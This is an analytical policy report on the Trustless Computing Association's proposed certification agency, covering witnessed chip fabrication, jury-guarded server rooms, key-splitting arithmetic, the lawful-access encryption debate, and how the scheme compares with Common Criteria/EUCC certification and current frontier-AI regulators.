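Publication could also help a criminal group or hostile state build the same device without its provisions for lawful access. The Trustless Computing Association's *TCCB Fab* replies that large states can already build such devices, and that smaller ones would need tight control of a chip factory. It adds that intelligence services could block a hostile group's deal with a factory or secretly insert flaws into the chips. This reply is awkward for a scheme that promises chips no intelligence service can corrupt, because if witnesses can keep saboteurs out of the agency's factory, a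 hostile state could use the same methods in a factory it controls.

If the other protections proved too weak, the association might keep some hardware designs secret and let randomly chosen citizens and elected officials oversee their inspection. Rival governments would then have to accept someone else's word about part of the hardware, a situation the agency should end.

Experts would examine each critical component and would have to put in extreme effort relative to its complexity. A reviewer who checks 100 lines of code an hour would need 100 hours for 10,000 lines, but 100,000 hours, or about 50 working years, for 10 million. The easiest way to meet this requirement is therefore to remove features, and the association expects certified systems to be slow and plain. Reviewers should have strong incentives, including ethical ones, to report flaws only to the certifier. The rules don't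 include a measure of complexity or a minimum number of hours, so the certifier would have to decide case by case when a review was sufficient.

**Witnessed fabrication.** Reviewing a design does not show that the factory followed it. The association quotes a 2005 statement by the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, that "trust cannot be added to integrated circuits after fabrication". Building a factory would not solve the problem, because someone would still have to watch what happened inside. The association puts the cost of a plant at €200 million for very old technology and €4 billion for the latest, and would rather spend money on oversight.

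The agency would hire an existing European factory that uses older, simpler processes to make all the chips in one continuous batch over a few days or weeks. Technicians would add their own sensors and copy the factory's quality-control data. At least five randomly chosen and trained citizens would watch alongside them and could film and photograph the process. The number of technicians is two in one passage and three or more per shift in another. One version also adds four witnesses elected by users.

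Citizens could notice an unexplained interruption, a swapped wafer or a technician who entered without permission. They could hardly see a change to a few of the millions of transistors on a chip, so the scheme relies on its technicians and sensors for that. The association itself says that a small factory performs 800 or more steps, and that nobody could later detect sabotage at dozens of them. The *Paradigms* require the five citizens to be present during "6-8 critical phases". Each phase may contain several of these vulnerable steps, but the rules would need to show that the phases cover all of them.

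The fabrication rule also limits what the agency could certify for AI. Frontier models run on the most advanced chips, and the plan avoids the huge Asian factories that make them. Seevik Controls would therefore have to work as a simple certified computer attached to thousands of uncertified ones. Whether this is enough depends on how well they are isolated from each other. If the uncertified chips could bypass the controller, they would be "critical" under the association's definition, and the system would fail certification.

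The provider would also have to vet staff, managers and shareholders who could weaken security. Everyone critically involved would carry heavy legal liability for sabotage or for ignoring procedures. Workers would assemble the devices behind glass on a busy street, under a live video stream. Users would receive training in person. If someone modified a device, it would warn the people its owner communicated with.

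### Who could enter the server rooms

Each service would keep its sensitive data and encryption keys in guarded rooms in at least three nations, at least one of them outside the military or intelligence alliances of the others. Nobody could administer the servers remotely. Anyone entering a room, for any reason, would need the presence and approval of at least five randomly chosen local citizens, together with a lawyer and two system administrators. The citizens could record anything and demand a copy of the software before and after each visit. Ten or more others might follow by video and add their approval through certified devices.

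The Trustless Computing Association's *TCCB Cloud* describes a different arrangement, with at least four sites in four nations. Each site has a storage room, a room where software analyses the data, and a room where people work, which is the only way into the other two. The two texts also differ on who may test the system. The *Paradigms* offer a full replica of the server rooms to anyone who pays the marginal cost of access, while *TCCB Cloud* reserves its replicas for people who can plausibly claim to be among the 200 most competent in the world.

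Under the rules for choosing jurors, the certifier samples and instructs 15 people every three months. When somebody needs access, it calls ten of them at random, and the process starts as soon as five arrive. This is quick, but it gives an attacker up to three months to identify and approach a small group. If the attacker bribed five of the 15, there would be about a 1 in 12 chance that all five were among the ten called, and they would then only have to arrive first. Choosing the five at random from those who came would make this harder.

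The rooms would let users recover their data after losing a password, and let heirs recover it after a user's death. They would also provide lawful access. If police in the host country wanted data about a local citizen, the jury would check that the court order was authentic and followed due process, and that any executive order was not blatantly unconstitutional. It would not assess the evidence against the suspect.

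Foreign governments would apply to a Judicial Board. Its 15 members would be recognised experts in international law, civil rights and public security who had held high office, for example on a leading international court or the highest court of a large democracy. They would deliberate remotely using certified devices and consider the evidence in the request and any they gathered themselves. The board could approve only requests that complied with the law of the certifier's home state, currently Switzerland. It would also consider international civil rights, international security, and the laws of both the requesting state and the target's state. The Trustless Computing Association's *From Crypto AG to digital democracy and peace* gives the example of the United States, which would need an international body's permission to intercept a Swedish parliamentarian's communications, but only the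 approval of five American jurors for a domestic case.

These criteria will sometimes conflict. A government might request the messages of an exile who insulted its ruler, which could be a crime under its own law and protected speech where the exile lives. The criteria are not ranked, so the result would depend heavily on who sat on the board. The jury would be little protection against a bad decision on a foreign request. *TCCB Cloud* has the board order the jury to release the data, so the citizens could witness the release but not refuse it.

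It is also unclear who would decide some cross-border cases. The local procedure covers a citizen's "personal computing", conversations between citizens of the host state, and conversations between foreigners who are both in the country. It does not mention conversations between a citizen and a foreigner abroad, although these make up a large part of international diplomacy.

Governments could opt out of the citizen juries for their own senior officials. A host state could choose another process, with five randomly chosen officials or even five members of a royal family. Democratic governments could set up national rooms for their own staff, where a jury of their own citizens would hear requests. These options would make the product easier for a foreign ministry to accept, but a conversation between two ministries would be only as safe as the weaker of their arrangements.

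Local law is a harder problem. The *Paradigms* allow rooms only in nations where jurors can refuse an apparently illegal demand without serious penalty. Yet *TCCB Cloud* accepts that every room remains subject to its host's law, and that this will sometimes mean obeying executive orders without meaningful judicial oversight. If a host no longer met the conditions, each user could agree to move to another country or withdraw their data, but armed officers could enter a room that same day, before the users had time to do either.

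### Splitting the keys

The last defence against such a raid is a "scorched earth procedure", in which a qualified majority of jurors could order the immediate destruction of all sensitive keys and data in the room. According to the rules, these would remain available in the provider's rooms in other countries, but an attacker who took one room would have only one-third of the keys required and would have to take the other two rooms as well.

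Under the simplest way of splitting a key among three rooms, both statements cannot be true. Suppose the key is the number 842. The provider picks two random numbers, 317 and 590, for the first two rooms, and gives the third room 935. Adding all three and keeping the last three digits gives back the key:

317 + 590 + 935 = 1842, which gives 842

Nobody can learn anything about the key from just two of these numbers, because the third could be anything. This is three-of-three secret sharing. It fits the claim that an attacker needs all three rooms, but if jurors destroy one room's number, nobody can recover the key from the other two. Copies of the encrypted data would survive elsewhere, but nobody could read them using the rooms alone. Users whose devices still held the key could read their data, but a user who had lost the password would lose all of it.

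Two-of-three sharing avoids that loss. The provider draws a straight line that starts at a height of 842 and rises by a secret amount, say 25, with each step. It stores the heights after the first three steps, 867, 892 and 917, in separate rooms. Any two heights determine the line and therefore its starting point, while a single height fits every possible starting point. Real systems use much larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around. The provider can now recover the keys if one room is destroyed, but an attacker needs to break into only two rooms to get them.

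The cost of this can be worked out if each room has an independent 5% chance of compromise over some period. For three-of-three sharing, the chance of a breach is

0.05³ = 0.000125, or 0.0125%

For two-of-three sharing, the attacker can succeed in exactly two rooms, in three different ways, or in all of them:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725, or 0.725%

Two-of-three sharing is therefore 58 times more likely to be breached. The table also includes the four-site version and shows the chance of losing a key if each room has an independent 5% chance of being destroyed.

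| Rooms needed to rebuild a key | Chance of a breach | Chance of losing the key | Survives the loss of one room? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% | No |
| 2 of 3 | 0.725% | 0.725% | Yes |
| 3 of 4 | 0.048% | 1.4% | Yes |
| 4 of 4 | 0.0006% | 18.5% | No |

Requiring keys from three of the four sites looks like the best compromise, and the association may have intended it. *TCCB Cloud* says that an attacker who held one site would have a third of the keys required, which fits a rule of three out of four. But the same sentence says the attacker would have to prevail in at least three other countries, which implies that all four are needed. An engineer could resolve this with one line in the specification, but a state would need to know which rule applied before it stored its secrets there.

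These figures hold only if the rooms are independent, as with the layers of protection in a safety case, but the rooms would have a lot in common. They would run the same software on the same chip design, approved by the same certifier, so a single flaw could open every room, however the provider split the keys. The Judicial Board is another shared weakness, because its orders apply in every country. Using different hardware and software in each room would reduce the danger, but it would multiply the number of designs experts had to review.

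### The dispute over lawful access

Most cryptographers oppose systems that give the authorities a way in, and the Trustless Computing Association agrees with much of their case. Its *Calls for lawful access mechanisms, the need for much better IT security* (2020) rejects the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip with such access that the American government promoted in 1993, and says that no government could safely require lawful access in ordinary phones and computers. The association's own proposal covers only new, simple, high-security systems that people would choose to use.

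For those systems, it argues that privacy and lawful access are a "both or neither" challenge. Since strong encryption reached the public in the 1990s, governments have kept their access by weakening standards, chips and operating systems and by stockpiling undisclosed flaws. Criminals and foreign spies can exploit many of the same flaws. Hacking a phone also weakens the evidence police find on it, because a suspect can argue that another intruder planted it. The association says high courts in Germany, France and Italy have contested such evidence. A well-guarded official means of access would give the police reliable evidence and remove governments' reason to sabotage devices.

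Guerreschi and Dhawan refer to the entrance's "inevitable added risk", and the Trustless Computing Association's *Why building a new democratic digital media platform is key* concedes that any solution will always add some risk. The association claims that the total risk of abuse would still be lower than with any secure system now available.

*Keys Under Doormats* (Abelson, Anderson and colleagues, 2015) makes the best-known case against such access. The paper, whose 15 authors include several inventors of modern cryptography, responded to American and British demands for access to encrypted messages and phones. It did not object to lawful surveillance orders as such, but argued that building in access would make everyone less secure. Some of its reasons apply to the association's scheme much more than others.

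Their strongest technical objection concerns forward secrecy. A modern messaging app makes a new key for each exchange and deletes it afterwards, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Any system that stores keys for the authorities loses this protection. *TCCB Cloud* would save partial, temporary keys to the rooms every day. Each temporary key could open only a limited amount, but an attacker who broke into enough rooms could read everything for which the rooms still held keys.

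Disclosing a key can also let whoever receives it forge messages, because many systems use the same key to encrypt a message and to prove who sent it. A diplomat could receive a fake message from a minister, and an AI control subsystem could receive a fake update or shutdown command. The association applies lawful access to both of its products without separating the right to read a system's records from the power to command it. The lawful-access rooms should probably hold no copies of an AI provider's shutdown keys.

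Another objection is complexity, since every new feature can interact with others and create flaws. Abelson and colleagues had in mind millions of apps and hundreds of thousands of developers, so this objection applies much less to one deliberately simple device. They also worried about concentrated targets, and gave examples. From 2004 to 2005, unknown intruders used the wiretapping functions of a Vodafone telephone switch to listen to about 100 senior Greek officials, including the prime minister, for ten months. When the US National Security Agency tested switches built to comply with wiretapping rules, it found security problems in every one. A network used by the world's diplomats would attract more capable attackers than a Greek phone company.

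In reply, the association proposes keeping the keys offline and splitting them between countries. Abelson and colleagues recognise these as normal protections for very valuable keys, but say they become impractical when the police need rapid access. The Trustless Computing Association's *From Crypto AG to cyber democracy, liberty and peace* also says that the body could process urgent requests within one to two hours. In that time, a 15-member board would have to study the evidence if the request was foreign, and five jurors and a lawyer would then have to reach the rooms in at least two countries, possibly in the middle of the night. A target of a day or two would be more believable, but of little use to police trying to stop an attack.

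The same text cites the precedent of Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened encryption machines to more than 100 governments. The CIA and West German intelligence secretly controlled the company for decades. The association argues that this proves a "front door" can admit only the intended parties. The case is poor evidence for an open scheme, because it depended on customers not knowing about the weakness, and the intended parties were the ones abusing it. The two agencies also might not have known if another intelligence service had found the same weakness.

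Later experts have mostly restated the case against access with newer examples. In *The Ongoing Crypto Wars*, the Belgian cryptographer Preneel (2026) adds Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that reached the wiretapping systems of American telephone companies. He concludes that no known solution offers a reasonable trade-off, and that access will not help against clever criminals and spies, who will use something else. The question remains unsettled in Europe, where the Commission promised a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026.

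*Lawful access to encrypted data* (2026), by Austria's national computer emergency team, CERT.at, comes closer to the association's design. It notes that key-splitting methods from the academic literature easily yield something that looks "perfectly workable on a PowerPoint slide". A secure implementation is far harder, because systems usually fail through bad settings, timing leaks or poor random numbers rather than faulty mathematics. But CERT.at also favours technical limits over purely legal ones, and observes that a method requiring physical access to a device is much harder to abuse from abroad. The association's rooms apply a similar idea to servers. If the rooms really are independent, they also meet CERT.at's condition that no single breach should expose millions of users.

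CERT.at also asks whether European governments would put police access into their own secure communication systems. The association answers that they would, since elected officials would use the device and a court could order their interception. But the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations makes foreign diplomats' official correspondence inviolable, so a board that approved a request for an embassy's messages would be helping to breach the convention.

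Much of the disagreement comes from comparing the association's device with different baselines. Suppose, using invented numbers, that today's best phone has a 20% chance of compromise over some period, and that the association's device would have a 2% chance without lawful access and a 5% chance with it. Both sides could then be right. The association compares 5% with 20% and finds a large improvement, while cryptographers compare 5% with 2% and find that lawful access more than doubles the risk. Cryptographers would ask why not build the device without lawful access.

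The association answers with a political argument that states will not tolerate security at that level without a way in. Some evidence supports this. Preneel recounts how the British government demanded access to encrypted Apple cloud data in February 2025, after which Apple withdrew its strongest protection in the United Kingdom. European police have also broken into or shut down several encrypted phone networks popular with criminals. But strongly encrypted messaging apps remain legal in most democracies. The association would say that governments tolerate those apps because they can hack the phones that run them, which is plausible, since Preneel lists hacking among the police's main alternatives. The cryptographers leave open the problem that police can rely on flaws in everybody's phones only if somebody keeps those flaws unrepaired.

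But the association's scheme would not end that practice. Criminals would go on using ordinary phones, so governments would still want ways into them. Member states' promise to disclose flaws would cover only certified systems, and nobody could verify that they had disclosed them all. Espionage is an even bigger problem. Lawful access would meet the needs of police with warrants, but no impartial board would let intelligence services read rival governments' messages, so they would still have reason to attack the devices. Spies are also the attackers who matter most, because the agency's main customers would be diplomats and AI developers.

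### What exists so far

The Trustless Computing Association has built a proof-of-concept device and published a video of it. It has also written the certification rules and designed much of the supply chain on paper, but it has not reported a certified device, a batch of witnessed chips or a working server room. According to its *Traction with nation states*, the technical work with partners would mostly build on two technologies, both sensible starting points. They are seL4, a small operating-system core whose developers have proved mathematically that its code meets its specification, and RISC-V, an open standard for processors. Seevik Controls is at an earlier stage than the phone because the association had not fully updated its plans since the 2023 turn to AI.

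The certifier is also mostly a plan. The Trustless Computing Association's *Governance* calls the quality of the certifier's governance "the only reason to believe" that it will apply its rules reliably. An assembly of 75 to 85 members would take over after at least seven diverse nations had joined. States and intergovernmental organisations would have 30% of the votes, and randomly chosen citizens, former parliamentarians and a scientific board would have 15% each. User groups and technology partners would share most of the rest, although the published percentages add up to only 95. No state has joined, though the association says that the UN's computing centre and the Red Cross have shown interest.

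In June 2023 the promoters estimated that the secure communication system would cost less than CHF 100 million and take under two years, because it needs no new inventions, has modest performance targets and can reuse open, well-tested designs. This may be fair for a device, but it is optimistic for a service that also needs guarded rooms on several continents, overseen factories, trained juries and agreements with every host government. The promoters have published no independent costing. *TCCB Cloud* foresees at most 11 founding partners paying an average of CHF 2 million each, and the total of CHF 22 million would not cover the upper estimate. In autumn 2024 the Trustless Computing Association relied on two full-time volunteers and was seeking $80,000 to cover its essential operations.

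## How the IT Security Agency would meet existing security certifiers

Governments have certified the security of IT products for decades. Many do so under the Common Criteria, an international standard for checking whether a product has the security its maker claims. The IT Security Agency would have to replace this system, join it or work alongside it.

### A module in today's system

Suppose a German company builds a module that controls access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model, so the developer encrypts them and stores the key in the module, a sealed box in the data centre. The module releases the key only to approved servers, and only after two members of staff agree.

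The company could apply to the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), Germany's cybersecurity agency. BSI's *IT security certification* sets out the steps. The company first writes a "security target" with help from BSI and a licensed laboratory. This document describes the module and its surroundings, the threats the module should resist, the functions that counter those threats and the level of testing the company wants. The laboratory, which the company pays, then studies the design and tries to break in. BSI monitors each evaluation so that different laboratories reach comparable results, then issues the certificate with a report.

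The certificate is only as useful as the security target. If the target assumes that administrators are honest, a certified module might still release its key to two bribed administrators. Protection profiles reduce this problem by setting standard requirements for a type of product. ENISA's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM* (2026) records that in April 2026 France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, certified a profile for the small security chips in PCs and servers. An American industry group holds the certificate, and a Thales laboratory evaluated the profile. A similar profile for weight-access modules could require protection against bribed staff, whether or not a manufacturer wanted to claim it.

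The seven Evaluation Assurance Levels, EAL1 to EAL7, measure how thoroughly the laboratory checks the claims. The laboratory needs the source code or hardware drawings only from EAL4 up, and the higher levels also require a formal security model. Buyers have better evidence that a product meets its security target at EAL7 than at EAL3, but the EAL7 product does not necessarily protect them against more threats.

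A separate scale called AVA_VAN, with levels from 1 to 5, grades how strong an attacker the product can resist. The laboratory gives each attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the design, access and equipment it needs. Some hardware has its own points table, but the general one is enough to show the method. Suppose the easiest attack on the module takes two months (7 points), an expert (6), sensitive design documents (7), moderately difficult access (4) and specialised equipment (4):

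7 + 6 + 7 + 4 + 4 = 28

Level 5 requires at least 25 points, so the module would pass.

### The European scheme

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the EUCC, the EU's own scheme based on the Common Criteria. Its two levels are "substantial", for AVA_VAN 1 and 2, and "high", for AVA_VAN 3 to 5. Manufacturers may not assess themselves, and testers must work independently of certifiers. AVA_VAN 4 and 5 are normally open only to products with an agreed testing method, mainly smart cards and hardware in tamper-resistant casings. The weight-access module would probably fall under the tamper-resistant hardware, so it could reach the top level today.

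The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, drafts the certification schemes and publishes the certificates, but does not issue them. Each member state has a national authority that supervises the certifiers, and some of these authorities also certify. ENISA (2025) interviewed several of them. Germany's BSI does both jobs in separate divisions, and about 20 of its 1,700 employees work on supervision. France's ANSSI also does both, while Sweden is leaving EUCC certification to private bodies. A certificate at the "high" assurance level is free in Spain, where the national authority issues it, but carries a fee in the Netherlands, which relies on private certifiers.

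A certificate normally lasts up to five years, and every module the company sells must be identical to the one the laboratory tested. If someone finds a flaw, the company must analyse it and propose a remedy. The certifier withdraws the certificate if the flaw is serious and nobody can fix it. The December 2025 amendment, reproduced in Europalov's *Kommisjonens gjennomføringsforordning (EU) 2025/2462* (2025), treats the repair of an exploitable flaw as a major change that should lead to re-evaluation. An AI developer should install an urgent repair at once, but it might then be running a version that no laboratory has examined.

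### How far a certificate travels

Members of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement agree to accept one another's certificates. Common Criteria's *News and Events* (2025) lists 36 participants as of August 2025. About half of them issue certificates, and the others only accept them. China and Russia are not members.

The members accept much less than the full range of levels. According to BSI's *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, the 2014 arrangement covers certificates up to EAL2 and those based on profiles the members developed together. The previous arrangement covered them up to EAL4. Common Criteria's *CCRA Vision Statement* (2012) explains that shared profiles should make results more repeatable and comparable. All the members supported such profiles, but two objected to the EAL2 limit for everything else.

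The German module's "high" certificate would therefore count in full throughout the EU. Without a shared profile, however, the United States or Japan would only have to recognise the part up to EAL2, which does not include source code review. Even friendly governments have not promised to trust each other's most demanding evaluations, and the Trustless Computing Association wants rival governments to accept an even more demanding one. Letting both sides watch the work would ease suspicions of cheating, but a deep evaluation also depends heavily on the evaluators' skill.

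The United Kingdom stopped issuing Common Criteria certificates in 2019 for different reasons, although it still accepts them. Its National Cyber Security Centre said that good security also depends on system design, awareness of threats and a fast response, and that evaluating single products was becoming less relevant. Developers and buyers had also shown little demand. The IT Security Agency's plan partly addresses this criticism because it covers server rooms and staff as well as devices, but it still relies on slow, detailed inspection of each design.

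### The same module under the agency

The association's *Trustless Computing Paradigms* would require the company to publish the module's code and hardware designs, have its chips made in front of witnesses, and accept the rules on server rooms and lawful access.

Much of the technical review would repeat what the German laboratory had done. Factory oversight would also partly overlap, since existing certifiers inspect production sites too. The Trustless Computing Association wants its oversight of chip-making to substantially exceed both Common Criteria site certification at EAL5 to EAL7 and the American government's Trusted Foundry Program, and to cost substantially less. Round-the-clock technicians, additional sensors and well-paid citizen witnesses seem unlikely to make inspection cheaper. The association would also choose factories that already have an EAL5+ certificate, so its scheme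 would build on existing certifiers' work.

This dependence could become a sensible division of labour. Under the EUCC, a laboratory that tests a device containing a certified chip can use the evidence from the chip's evaluation. The agency could likewise accept BSI's work on the module and concentrate on what BSI does not check, such as whether witnesses saw the whole batch being made and who can enter the server room.

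Other parts of the two systems conflict. The most serious conflict is that the agency would be both a developer and a certifier. Applus+, a testing company with laboratories in Spain, told ENISA that it had to separate its consultants from its evaluators to work under the EUCC. The agency would probably have to move its development work into a separate body before a European authority could accredit it.

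They also treat secrecy differently. EUCC laboratories see source code under protections against disclosure, whereas the association wants anyone to be able to read it. A manufacturer may publish its own designs, but its suppliers might refuse to publish theirs. Publication would also lower the module's score, because an attacker no longer needs to obtain sensitive documents:

7 + 6 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 21

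The module would drop from AVA_VAN 5 to AVA_VAN 4 even though nothing inside it had changed. The association could reply that a capable state would steal the documents anyway, and that open review might find the flaw before the product went on sale. Both points are reasonable, but the open module would still get a lower grade than a secret one with the same flaw.

The Common Criteria standard does not prohibit lawful access, so the company could declare the function in its security target and the laboratory could test whether unauthorized parties were able to use it. But a protection profile that prohibited the export of keys would rule out lawful access.

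The association's best reason for not using the EUCC is that governments are unlikely to trust each other's certifiers with information about flaws. A manufacturer's report to its certifier may explain how to exploit a flaw. The certifier must leave out those details when it informs the national authority, but in Germany and France the two can be parts of the same agency. Germany's agency, the BSI, answers to the interior ministry, and Sweden's authority belongs to its defence procurement agency. Beijing is unlikely to believe that such agencies would never share a flaw in an AI control system with their countries' intelligence services, and Western governments would have the same doubt about a Chinese certifier.

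### Three ways to give the certificate force

A certificate matters only if buyers, certifiers or regulators have to take account of it. The agency could seek this through mutual recognition, government purchasing rules or a treaty obligation.

| Route | What existing certifiers would have to do | Whom it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual recognition | Accept the agency's evaluations as equivalent and join in checks of each other's work | Manufacturers selling in the participating markets |
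| Purchasing rules | Add the certificate to any approved product lists they manage | Firms that want government business |
| Treaty obligation | Apply the agency's standard, or leave the work to the agency | All firms the treaty covers in member states |

The EUCC regulation provides for mutual recognition agreements with "third countries", and an intergovernmental organisation is not a country. Either the EU would have to change the rule or Switzerland, where the certification body is currently based, would have to sign. The partner must have an independent public authority that can investigate and impose effective penalties, as well as procedures for handling complaints and flaws. For "high" certificates, the agreement must also set up peer assessment. Peers inspect European certifiers at that level at least every five years, usually on site.

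The worldwide arrangement offers a more encouraging precedent. Australia and New Zealand ran a joint certification authority for many years, until New Zealand stopped issuing certificates in 2021, though the two are close allies with similar security policies.

Getting certifiers to recognise each other's certificates would be a bigger problem than legal form. The Trustless Computing Association considers even the best known chip-making standards "far from sufficiently mitigating" the risk of sabotage, so it could hardly accept certificates based on those standards as equal to its own. Existing certifiers would then have little reason to recognise a body that did not recognise them.

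A single government could introduce purchasing rules without a treaty. ENISA gives two examples: products on an American government list must conform to an American or shared protection profile, and Spain's catalogue of security products requires at least EAL2. Government demand could make a large difference, since Britain stopped issuing certificates partly because the market was small, and the Swedish authority says that demand for the EUCC is still limited.

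AI developers would buy the weight-access module, so a government would have to require any developer that sold it AI services to use certified modules. This would affect a frontier developer only if the government was an important customer. The United States could influence American developers this way, but the small states that the association first hoped to recruit probably could not.

European certification is voluntary unless EU or national law makes it compulsory, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2 Changes to the EU cybersecurity certification framework* (2026). The Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products, may create a middle ground between voluntary and compulsory certification. ENISA and the Commission are working out how an EUCC certificate could count as evidence that a product complies with the act. The technical rules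 are still being issued, and the first European standard to support the act was published on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

An AI treaty could accept the agency's certificate as one way to prove that a control subsystem is secure. BSI and ANSSI could then test products against the agency's standard and keep their role. A treaty that made the agency the only certifier would take this work away from them. EU members might not be free to agree to such a treaty, because the Cybersecurity Act stops them from creating new national schemes for products that an EU scheme already covers. The EU itself might therefore have to join.

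### The national-security exemptions

All three routes allow exceptions for national security. The agreement by SOG-IS (1999), the group of European governments whose system the EUCC replaced, let members refuse to recognise a certificate if the product would protect classified information. The worldwide arrangement has a similar exception. The World Trade Organization's procurement agreement also lets governments set aside its rules for purchases indispensable to national security. A treaty could rule out such exceptions, but military powers would be unlikely to sign one that let outsiders decide how they protect their secrets.

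The exemptions would be a bigger problem for the diplomatic phone than for the AI module. Foreign ministries would use the phone for classified conversations, so they could ignore the agency's certificate under any of the three routes. A private company's model weights are usually unclassified, so the exemptions would apply only if a government classified them or used the model militarily. Governments are most likely to do this with the most powerful models, so the agency might lose access to the systems that most needed its controls.

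Even for ordinary civilian products, governments consider where the supplier comes from. In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would give mobile operators at most 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' components from key parts of their networks. According to Le Monde Informatique's article *Cybersecurity Act* (2026), which cites Politico, member states have dropped a plan to designate risky countries because they feared Chinese retaliation. Huawei could face restrictions even without such a list. The proposal was still a draft at the end of November.

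Cullen International adds that certification schemes under the proposal would address only technical risks. The EU would therefore test products in one process and judge suppliers in another. The association hopes that sufficiently open testing can make the supplier's nationality irrelevant, but European governments have been unwilling to rely on testing alone.

### What remains uncovered in frontier AI

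An EUCC certificate must state exactly which parts of a product it covers, and the module's certificate would cover only the sealed box, not the servers, the network or the staff. Once the module releases the key, servers decrypt the weights and load them into the memory of many chips, where a thief could copy them without touching the module. Philippe Blot of ENISA lists organisations and whole systems among the things that the EU framework does not yet certify. The Common Criteria community revised its guidance on evaluating products in the cloud in March 2025, but the EU's planned cloud scheme still had no final draft in early 2026.

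Other standards fill some of this gap. ISO/IEC 27001 sets requirements for how an organisation manages information security, and ISO/IEC 22237 covers data centre buildings, including their physical protection. Neither gives a developer a target for resisting foreign intelligence services. The EU's AI Act requires "adequate" cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure, but does not specify what level is adequate. The American research institute RAND came closer to such a target in 2024, when it proposed five security levels for model weights, ranging from stopping amateurs to withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states. But these levels are recommendations rather than a certification scheme, so they do not provide the independent finding that a rival government would want.

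AI also affects how long a certificate remains meaningful. Suppose new AI tools let a merely proficient attacker break into the published version of the module in a week instead of needing an expert for two months:

1 + 3 + 0 + 4 + 4 = 12

The module would now pass only AVA_VAN 1 and 2, although its certificate might be valid for years more. The 2025 amendment allows certifiers to reassess an unchanged product when the threats change, and to withdraw the certificate if the product fails. They would need to reassess equipment that protects frontier models on a regular schedule, probably at least once a year.

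Most of these gaps call for new requirements rather than a new institution. A protection profile could cover weight-access modules, a new testing method could cover AI servers, and an EU scheme could cover whole data centres. In *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks*, Rice and Lindsey Curtet (2025) argue for adapting existing cybersecurity frameworks where possible and propose a five-step method for deciding when a new one is necessary. They address the use of AI in attacks rather than the theft of models, and they assumed that AI would not change the basic nature of cyber risks in the short term. That assumption looks less safe nearly two years later, but the argument for starting with existing laboratories does not depend on it, because they already have evaluators who can attack secure hardware and a new agency would have to recruit from the same small group of experts.

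The present system is slow. The EU passed its Cybersecurity Act in April 2019, but the first certification scheme under it did not apply until February 2025, almost six years later. The National Law Review reports that the proposed revision would generally require ENISA to draft a scheme within a year of a request. The Commission would still need time to adopt it. Creating the IT Security Agency would hardly be quicker, since states would have to negotiate and ratify a treaty before the agency could start writing the same technical rules.

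Rival governments would still distrust each other under a better standard, and UN talks on cybersecurity cover state behavior rather than product certification. But China has adopted the Common Criteria text as a national standard, so the two sides could start from the same text. They could form a joint team to evaluate the few devices needed to verify an AI agreement, with laboratories from both sides testing samples from the same batch. The joint team would still require a political agreement between rivals, but it would not require an agency that also certified diplomatic phones and set rules for social media.

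## How the agencies would meet existing AI regulators

Frontier AI regulation has no counterpart to the Common Criteria, so the AI Safety Agency would have to deal with separate national and European authorities with very unequal powers. China's regulators and the EU's AI Office can order a company to withdraw a service or a model, while the American and British testing bodies usually need the company's consent even to examine one.

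### What four authorities can do

The table gives the legal position in December 2026.

| Authority | Demand information? | Test models? | Fine? | Stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Yes | Yes, and it can compel access | Yes | Yes, once a model is on the market |
| US centre for AI testing | No | With the developer's consent, or if the model is public | No | No |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | With the developer's consent, or if the model is public | No | No |
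| China's regulators | Yes | Yes, before a public launch | Yes, mostly under other laws | Yes, for services offered to the public in China |

**The European Union.** Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind well-known chatbots. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Office can request documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require the provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* adds that the Commission can restrict a model's access to the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters,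 and can fine a company just for refusing an information request.

A company can release a model without the Office's approval. The Office normally asks for documents, evaluates the model if they leave serious doubts, and orders a restriction or withdrawal only if a serious risk remains. The company can challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice, but the plan for the AI Safety Agency includes no way to appeal.

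The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus, in which the Commission had proposed delaying the duties for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, written during the negotiations, found that this delay did not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models. Its greater concern was staffing, and it cited a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that at least 160 people should supervise these models by 2030. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office is adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and can interview company employees during an investigation. The Office's first formal requests to AI laboratories were for information about security, and the consultancy Nemko Digital stresses that they are not findings against anyone.

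In the United States, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created a voluntary process for the government to see models before release. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA run it. They use a classified test of hacking ability, and the NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing the model with other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise any mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

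Officials finished the details in August, but the White House had not published them as of September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Developers and other governments therefore know the scheme's outline but not its tests or thresholds.

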